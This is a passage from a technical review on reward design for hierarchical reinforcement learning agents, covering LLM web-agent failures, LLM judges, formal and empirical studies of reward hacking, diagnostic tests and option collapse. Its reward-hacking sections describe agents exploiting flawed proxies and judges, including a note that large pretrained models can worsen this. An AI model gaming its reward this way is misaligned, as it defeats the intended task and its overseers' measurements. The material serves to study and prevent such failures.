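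HICRA's benefits varied between models. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it raised accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition from 68.5% to 73.1% for 2024 and from 60.0% to 65.1% for 2025, but lowered it slightly on an olympiad test. With Llama-3.1-8B, it improved scores on four of six tests and lowered them on the other two. With Qwen2.5-7B, it beat GRPO on all six tests but tied with ORZ, another existing method, on four of them. Wang and colleagues did not test agents that act in an environment, where execution can be much harder than arithmetic.

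### Find out which level failed

Web browsing is one such environment. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested three small models on 104 tasks on live websites. A model first wrote a plan, then tried to carry out each subgoal with clicks, searches and typed text. To separate planning from execution, they also gave the models plans based on experts' annotations.

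Even with these human plans, GPT-5 nano completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of plans and succeeded on 36.4% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its attempts to go directly to a URL led to a page that didn't exist. In one error, the subgoal was to filter jobs by the Safety department, but the agent clicked a "Safety" link that led to the company's safety practices.

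The models' own plans also had faults. When GPT-5 nano planned in ordinary language, it used an average of 5.5 subgoals, compared with 3.0 in the human plans, and 29% of its steps had no match in the human plans. When it planned in PDDL, a formal language for specifying what must be true before and after each step, only 15% of its steps had no match, and the plans worked almost as well as the human ones.

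For these agents, a reward based only on task success would often punish good plans. If a good plan had a 36.4% chance of success on every task, one attempt would fail 64% of the time, and four independent attempts would all fail 16% of the time. A designer would do better to reward the lower level separately for completing subgoals, and to judge each plan over several attempts or with a more capable executor. Using a more capable executor again raises the question of whether a good plan should suit the current lower level or the fully trained one.

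Letting the model revise its plan once, after it had explored the site, raised subgoal completion and task success, but the revised plans resembled the human ones less. In PDDL, the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Part of that rise is probably due to the instructions, which told the model to leave out steps it had already completed. Still, a reward for resembling a human plan could penalise a revision that suits the lower level better.

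These results differ from those of Wang and colleagues, who found that planning became the main obstacle. In mathematics, the models could soon carry out most steps reliably, whereas on live websites they often failed at a single click. All three web models were small and inexpensive and received pages only as text, so stronger agents may have different weaknesses. Designers can run the same test by giving their own agent plans known to be good and measuring how often it still fails.

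### Judge a subgoal written in words

The simplest way to reward a subgoal is by whether the whole task succeeds. A plan that only sounds good can't earn this reward, provided that the test of success is reliable. However, in a long episode the reward gives little information about any one subgoal. The task can fail because of a bad click after a good subgoal, or succeed despite a bad subgoal that the lower level ignores.

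Learned values, such as those in HiPER, distribute credit for the final result among earlier decisions, but they are still predictions. Zhang argues that such estimates, like other models' judgments, remain proxies for a subgoal's real effect unless the designer checks them. The most direct check is to try two subgoals from the same environment state, let the same policy choose everything that follows, and compare the average results. In the kitchen, the designer would restore the state just after the agent picked up the cup, then run "clean the cup" and "go to the cabinet" many times each.

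A saved transcript isn't enough for this check because it may omit something that affects the result. Suppose an agent searches a shop when a hidden setting is on, browses the menus when it is off, and always succeeds. We can't tell from its transcripts whether searching would have failed with the setting off or browsing would have failed with it on. Restoring the full state is often possible in a simulator but usually not on a live website.

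A rule-based checker can give feedback sooner. In a simulated kitchen, it can test whether the cup is clean and in the agent's hand. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists such rules as one of three main sources of reward, alongside models trained on labelled preferences and language models that act as judges. Rules work best for results that a program can verify, such as a correct answer or code that passes its tests. For an open-ended subgoal, someone first has to translate the subgoal into a test. A language model could write the test, as in L2HR, but a poorly translated test will reward the wrong result. In the web study, a rule that checked only for a click on "Safety" would have accepted the wrong link.

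Another language model can judge sentences that no rule covers. Aghzal and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to decide whether each subgoal had been met, and they agreed with its judgment in 41 of 50 cases. For the final result, they agreed in 43 of 50. If its errors were independent, a judge with an 82% chance of being right about each subgoal would be right about all three in a typical human plan only 55% of the time. Such a judge may be useful for measuring an average, but during training the agent will repeat whatever the judge approves, including behaviour it approves by mistake.

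A model can also learn to score intermediate steps from human labels, which are expensive. Designers can instead generate labels automatically by having a model try to finish the task several times from each step and counting the successes. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that these labels are often worse than human ones, and that keeping only those a judging model agrees with improves their quality. For an agent that sets subgoals, the labels would also depend on the lower level's skill, since a good subgoal can look bad when a weak lower level pursues it.

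Rewarding every completed subgoal is unsafe even when completion is judged accurately, because an agent that writes its own subgoals can choose trivial ones. It can write "look at the countertop", complete it in one turn and then write another just like it. With 1 point per subgoal and 10 for the task, eleven of these would earn more than cleaning the cup and putting it away. The bonus for staying in cell 0 of the corridor has the same problem. PilotRL's score for ease of execution creates a weaker version of it, since simple steps are easier to follow.

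Potential-based shaping is a safer design. The designer fixes the milestones before the episode begins, for example "holding the cup", "cup clean" and "cup in the cabinet", and uses the number achieved so far as the potential. The model then can't increase its total reward by inventing or repeating milestones, but a checker or judge still has to recognise each one correctly.

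## Find and repair a misspecified upper-level reward

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high specified reward in a way that lowers the intended one. In the small examples so far, simple arithmetic was enough to find the flaw. With a trained agent, the designer has to find it using only learning curves and recorded behaviour, and either level may have caused a bad result.

### When a reward is safe to maximise

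Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its return under the specified reward, or proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and an increase in the proxy return can never lower the true one.

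Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. A plan with a higher proxy reward then cleans at least one more of those two rooms, and skipping the kitchen can at most cancel that gain in true value.

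That proxy becomes hackable once the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times out of ten earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that a return is a weighted sum,

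$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If two rewards rank policies differently, some small change in these visits raises one sum and lowers the other, and a policy that can randomise can make that change. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help. For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy does exist, but the attic example shows that an obvious simplification may not be one.

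Potential-based shaping passes the test because it adds the same amount to every policy's return, while almost any other bonus or penalty fails. The result also applies to the corridor agent's upper level as long as the lower level is fixed, because the upper level's problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process.

However, a hackable reward only makes it possible for a policy to raise the proxy return while lowering the true one, and training may never find such a policy. The definition even counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true one, though, as Skalse and colleagues remark, an agent is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. For a designer, this means testing the trained behaviour, since there will rarely be a proof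 that the reward is harmless.

### More capable agents and flawed rewards

Whether training finds a bad trade depends partly on how capable the agent is. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained flat agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave the right aims the wrong weights, while others measured an aim poorly or in only part of the environment.

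As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, suddenly in four of them. In one simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This kept the many cars on the highway moving fast and left the stopped car's passengers stuck.

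The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, including cases with reward hacking, so a high correlation early in training is poor evidence that the proxy is safe. Greater capability was not always harmful. In Riverraid, larger networks rewarded for surviving without shooting flew better, which also raised their game score.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they tested did little better than chance on at least one task.

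Later work has not solved the problem. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning and concluded that large pretrained models can make reward hacking worse. The accounts were chosen for being surprising, so they can't show how common reward hacking is. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) proposes giving less weight to rewards on which several value networks or human annotators disagree. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on flat agents with simulated annotators. The method relies on disagreement being greatest where the reward is most wrong. A programmed bonus for each subgoal reached is the same size every time, so the method could fail to discount it once the value networks agree.

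None of these experiments varied a lower level's skill. But a lower level that learns to reach more subgoals gives the upper level more ways to collect a badly designed bonus, even if the upper level's network stays the same size. So a designer should repeat any test for reward hacking after the lower level has improved.

### Where the error can lie

A hierarchy has five places for a mistake, and each leaves different signs:

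| Source of the error | Typical sign | Level that exploits it |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | The agent reaches its subgoals and earns more reward, but does the intended task worse | Upper |
| Subgoal reward | The lower level earns more without reaching its subgoals or stopping there | Lower |
| Added bonus or charge | Total reward rises while the task reward within it falls | Whichever level receives it |
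| Goal space | The agent reaches its subgoals, but its score stays below what the task allows | Usually neither |
| Rule for ending a subtask | Subtasks last one step or a whole episode | The level that controls the ending |

The in-game score in NetHack, a dungeon game, is a flawed task reward. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, point out that an agent can raise it without limit by staying on the first dungeon level and killing weak enemies as they appear. They instead reward the agent for revealing new parts of the map, which is finite. The flaw in the score also affects flat agents, but it may be harder to notice in a hierarchy because the lower level can carry out every instruction perfectly.

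Most published examples of reward hacking involve flat agents. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which trains each level inside a learned model of the environment, describes several problems in a hierarchical agent, mainly at the lower level. If the subgoal reward is minus the remaining distance, the lower level may end the episode early to avoid further penalties. Suppose cell 12 of the corridor held a pit that ended the episode, and an agent in cell 11 had cell 7 as its subgoal. Walking to cell 7 would earn −3, −2, −1 and 0, a total of −6, whereas falling into the pit would earn a single −5.

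A positive reward for being close has the opposite effect. In the paper's experiments, the lower level avoided states that ended the episode, often even when one of them was its subgoal. For example, suppose the subgoal is cell 12 and the reward is 1/(1 + distance to the subgoal). Stepping from cell 11 into cell 12 earns 1 and ends the episode, but four steps back and forth between cells 10 and 11 earn about 1.7. The lower level also jittered around subgoals it had already reached, which made the recorded episodes longer and less rewarding. The repair was to hide the environment's episode endings from the lower level and to end its practice runs when it reached the subgoal.

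*HILONet* (2020), which learns from observations of an expert, rewards the upper level when the lower level reaches its subgoal, and also for choosing subgoals that advance the task. Without the second reward, the first would favour easy subgoals, like those of the agent that lingered in cell 0. Zhou and colleagues warn that giving the lower level a bonus for unfamiliar states could make the agent neglect its subgoal. MENTOR therefore trains one lower-level policy to explore with the bonus and another to reach subgoals without it, and both learn from the same data.

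A poor goal space usually gives neither level anything to exploit. The corridor agent that could choose only blocks of cells as subgoals stopped one step short of the reward because no subgoal described that last step. An upper level that plans with a learned model is an exception. *Exploring the limits* argues that it may choose abstract actions that never occurred in the model's training data and for which the model wrongly predicts high rewards. A flat agent would try the plan, fail and correct its model. In a hierarchy, the agent's actual movements may never be translated back into the abstract action that was chosen, so the error can persist.

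### Subtasks that last one step or never end

Option-critic (2017) uses the task reward to learn each option's policy and when each option ends. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Johnson and Weitzenfeld, 2025) describes two ways it can collapse. Every option may shrink to a single action, or one option may run for the whole task, and in both cases the agent behaves like a flat one.

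Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, explain why options shrink. The ending rule learns from the difference between the value of the current option and the value of the best one:

$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - \max_{o'} Q(s,o') \le 0$$

A negative difference raises the probability of ending the option, and since the difference is never positive, nothing lowers that probability again. The reward gives no credit for staying with an option, so the termination rule drifts towards ending the option at every step.

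If the ending rule and the upper level use the same values, the ideal ending rule is provably identical to always ending after one step. If the upper level sometimes tries other options to explore, the rule can block this exploration by keeping the current option running. In the worst case, the reward lost this way grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The experiments used a grid of four rooms, without random disturbance and with four kinds of it. Compared with ending options at every step, learned endings cut the number of steps to the goal by 12% to 24% with two options but increased it by 11% to 37% with eight, so a designer who tested only two options would have drawn the wrong conclusion about eight.

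One remedy is to penalise the upper level for each switch, but too large a penalty causes the other collapse, in which the agent keeps one option throughout. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and a task takes 16 steps with a single option but 12 with two switches. Switching improves the return by 4 in total, so the agent will keep one option if the penalty is above 2 per switch. *The Termination Critic* (2019) instead trains the options' termination conditions on a separate objective that favours options with predictable results. This kept the options from all becoming the same policy, even though they shared one reward.

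Subtasks that shrink to one step do not necessarily hurt task performance. If switching carries no penalty and the agent can choose well at every step, it has no reason to commit to a longer subtask. Their length matters when the designer wants subtasks that people can follow or that another task can reuse, because the task reward does not include either aim.

### Five tests, in order

The following tests start with the cheapest and narrow down the cause.

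1. Compare the specified reward with an independent score that the agent never trains on, such as the number of steps to the target or a person's rating. Stop all learning and exploration first, because random actions can hide what a policy has learned. If the specified reward rises while the score falls, the upper-level reward is the main suspect. If neither rises, the agent may simply have failed to learn.
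2. Plot the distance to each subgoal and how often the lower level reaches it. Distant subgoals that it nearly always misses suggest that the charge for misses is too low. Very close subgoals that it always reaches suggest that the charge, or a bonus for success, is too high. If it misses subgoals at a moderate distance, the lower level or its reward is probably at fault. For options, plot how long each one lasts.
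3. Freeze the lower level, discard the upper level's old transitions and continue to train the upper level. An improvement points to the changing lower level. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* explains that, without a remedy, an upper level usually doesn't learn efficiently until the lower level has converged.
4. Replace the lower level with a perfect one. In a simulator, the designer can move the agent along the shortest path to its subgoal for up to one decision interval and charge for each step as usual. If the score improves at once, the old lower level was holding the agent back. If it improves only after the upper level has trained again, the upper level had adapted to the old one's weaknesses. If it stays low even then, the upper level's reward or goal space remains under suspicion.
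5. Remove one reward term at a time, train again and compare the independent scores. If the score rises, the missing term was misleading the agent. If it falls, the term was helping, perhaps only with exploration. If no removal helps, check the task reward and the goal space. Also try removing terms in pairs, because two bonuses may favour the same bad route.

A perfect lower level is hard to provide for a real robot. In a small grid, a designer can calculate which actions lead towards the goal and check each state separately. With eight options, Liu and Jing found that only 3.9% of states had no option that chose a correct action. In another 42.7%, at least one option would have acted correctly but the upper level picked one that didn't, so most of the remaining error was in the choice between options.

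### A worked case

In the two-door room, suppose the upper level can choose either door, the target, or a marker halfway between the near door and the target as a subgoal. The agent gets up to five steps per subgoal, and the doors lock behind it. Each step reduces the reward by 1. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 5 for the first time the agent reaches each subgoal.

| Route | Steps | Subgoals reached | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
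|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near door, marker, target | 13 | 3 | −13 | 2 |
| Far door, target | 9 | 2 | −9 | 1 |

Early in training the agent happens to use the far door, but later it switches to the near one. The specified reward rises from 1 to 2 while the trip grows from 9 to 13 steps, so the first test suggests a misspecified reward. In the second test, the lower level reaches every subgoal on time, so the lower level's own reward is an unlikely cause. Freezing the lower level and training the upper level further changes nothing. Replacing the lower level with a perfect one still gives a 13-step trip, because the old one already followed the shortest path to each subgoal.

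The fifth test shows that the bonus is at fault, because it favours the route with more places to collect it. The agent still uses the near door when the step penalty is removed, since 15 is more than 10, but when the bonus is removed it returns to the far door and finishes in 9 steps.

Any bonus below 4 would also make the far door the best choice again in this room, but that limit depends on the map. Replacing the bonus with potential-based shaping is safer because it can't change which route is best.

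An undertrained lower level can also cause the same 13-step trip. Suppose there is no bonus, but the lower level takes 12 steps to find the far door. The near route is now better by both the specified reward and the step count, at 13 steps against 16. Freezing the lower level again makes no difference. But with a perfect lower level and further training, the upper level switches to the far door and the trip falls to 9 steps. The upper level's reward was therefore correct, and the lower level needs more practice at reaching the far door.

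### Check whether the hierarchy helps

These tests assume that the agent should have an upper level. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, questioned this assumption using four tasks in which a simulated ant had to walk through a maze or push blocks. HIRO solved them well, while ordinary flat agents made almost no progress.

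They first separated two uses of the decision interval: how many steps each upper-level training example covered, and how long the agent kept a subgoal while exploring. Training examples needed to cover more than one step, but lengthening them further brought no consistent benefit. Keeping subgoals for longer during exploration helped on three of the four tasks.

Next, they trained a flat "shadow" agent on 70% its own experience and 30% HIRO's. It learned from rewards summed over several steps, which doesn't require a hierarchy. With three-step sums, it performed about as well as HIRO, except for a slight drop in the maze. The shadow agent had no subgoals, so the main benefit of the hierarchy was the experience it collected.

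They then built two flat methods that explore in a similar way. In one, the agent switched at random between a policy trained on the task and another trained to reach random places. In the other, it switched between five policies that all learned from the task reward. Each matched HIRO on three of the four tasks, and both worked better when the agent usually kept a policy for several steps before switching.

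This suggests that an upper-level reward may matter more for which states it leads the agent to visit during training than for how well it ranks subgoals at the end of training. But Nachum and colleagues trained on one task at a time and did not test whether a hierarchy makes skills easier to reuse.

Later results mostly support the role of exploration. The upper level in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* chooses how much weight the lower level should give to each of five rewards, such as those for finding food or better armour. After 40 billion steps of NetHack, this hierarchy did better than both a flat agent with added rewards and an earlier hierarchy that had to pick one reward at a time. Changing the upper level's discount made little difference, though heavy discounting should have hurt performance much more if the benefit came from long-range planning. Even with a discount near 0.99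 per step, the hierarchy beat a flat agent with 0.9995. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from exploration, but they do so largely by ruling out planning, so their evidence is less direct than that from the shadow experiment.

However, exploration bonuses alone may not be enough. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), flat agents got stuck in poor strategies even with these bonuses. A hierarchy trained only on the task reward did no better than the flat agents. The best agent combined a hierarchy with useful rewards for its options.

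Option-critic shows how a hierarchy can look useful because it hides a fault in the lower level. Its agents reach the goal faster when they have more options. Liu and Jing found that each option quickly fixed on the first action that looked good in a state and stopped trying others. A single option chose a wrong action in about 59% of states. The error rate per option hardly changed when the agent had eight, but it became less likely that all of them were wrong in the same state.

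To test this explanation, they trained agents for 500 episodes and then split each run into two copies. One copy continued as before, and the other took a random action 10% of the time. After 500 more episodes, they switched off the random actions and measured the number of steps to the goal:

| Options | Trained without random actions | Trained with random actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
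| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

The agent with one repaired option did about as well as the agent with eight unrepaired ones. Once the lower level explored properly, adding options did not help, partly because the same amount of training had to cover all of them.

Hierarchy is easier to justify when an agent faces several related tasks. *On the benefits of pixel-based hierarchical policies for task generalization* (2024) reports that hierarchical agents outperformed flat ones on their training tasks and on similar new ones. This fits the argument of Klissarov and colleagues that the benefit of reusing subtasks has to outweigh the effort of finding good ones.

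A designer should therefore train a strong flat agent before spending much time on the upper level's reward. The flat agent should receive the same extra rewards as the hierarchy, learn from sums of rewards over several steps, and keep to one course of action for a while when it explores. If it matches the hierarchy on a task that will only ever have one form, the upper level adds complexity for little benefit.

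### Why HIRO's scores differ between papers

Published scores often can't settle whether a new reward is better, because the same method scores very differently from one paper to the next. HIRO's success rates on tasks of the same names are:

| Source of the score | Training steps | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original HIRO paper, best policy of each run | 10 million | 99% | 92% | 66% |
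| Wang and colleagues' comparison of goal spaces | 5 million | 71% | 0% | 13% |
| Srivastava and Jerath's S3 paper | 5 million | 79% | 13% | 6% |
| Liu and Jing's HTB paper, final policy | 10 million | – | 0% | 10% |

Training for half as long explains some of the gap, but not the last row. Picking the best policy from each run, as the original paper did, favours lucky measurements. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 50% throughout training, and the designer tests it at 20 points with 10 episodes each. The best of the 20 results will average about 79%. Testing the chosen policy on new episodes would remove this bias.

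Experiments with the same task name can also differ in what the agent observes and which subgoals it may set. In their 2019 study, Nachum and colleagues limited HIRO's subgoals to the ant's horizontal position, trained for 10 million steps and used early stopping. In the HTB experiments, the agents could not observe the movable block. No published comparison has changed these settings one at a time, so it is unknown how much of the gap each explains.

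The number of training runs matters as well, since runs in these mazes often end in near-total success or near-total failure. If one run in five succeeds, a test with five runs will show no successes about a third of the time. Liu and Jing used 350 random seeds for their main grid experiments and compared both versions of an agent on each seed, which removes much of the variation. Even with 50 seeds, their neural-network experiments had wide confidence intervals. In one, learned endings appeared to cut the number of steps by 29%, but the 95% interval ran from a 59% reduction to a 20% increase.

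The most useful baseline for a change to the upper level's reward is usually the same code without that change. Both versions should get the same observations, goal space, number of training steps and tuning effort. The comparison should use the independent score, because a new bonus raises the specified reward even when the agent's behaviour stays the same.
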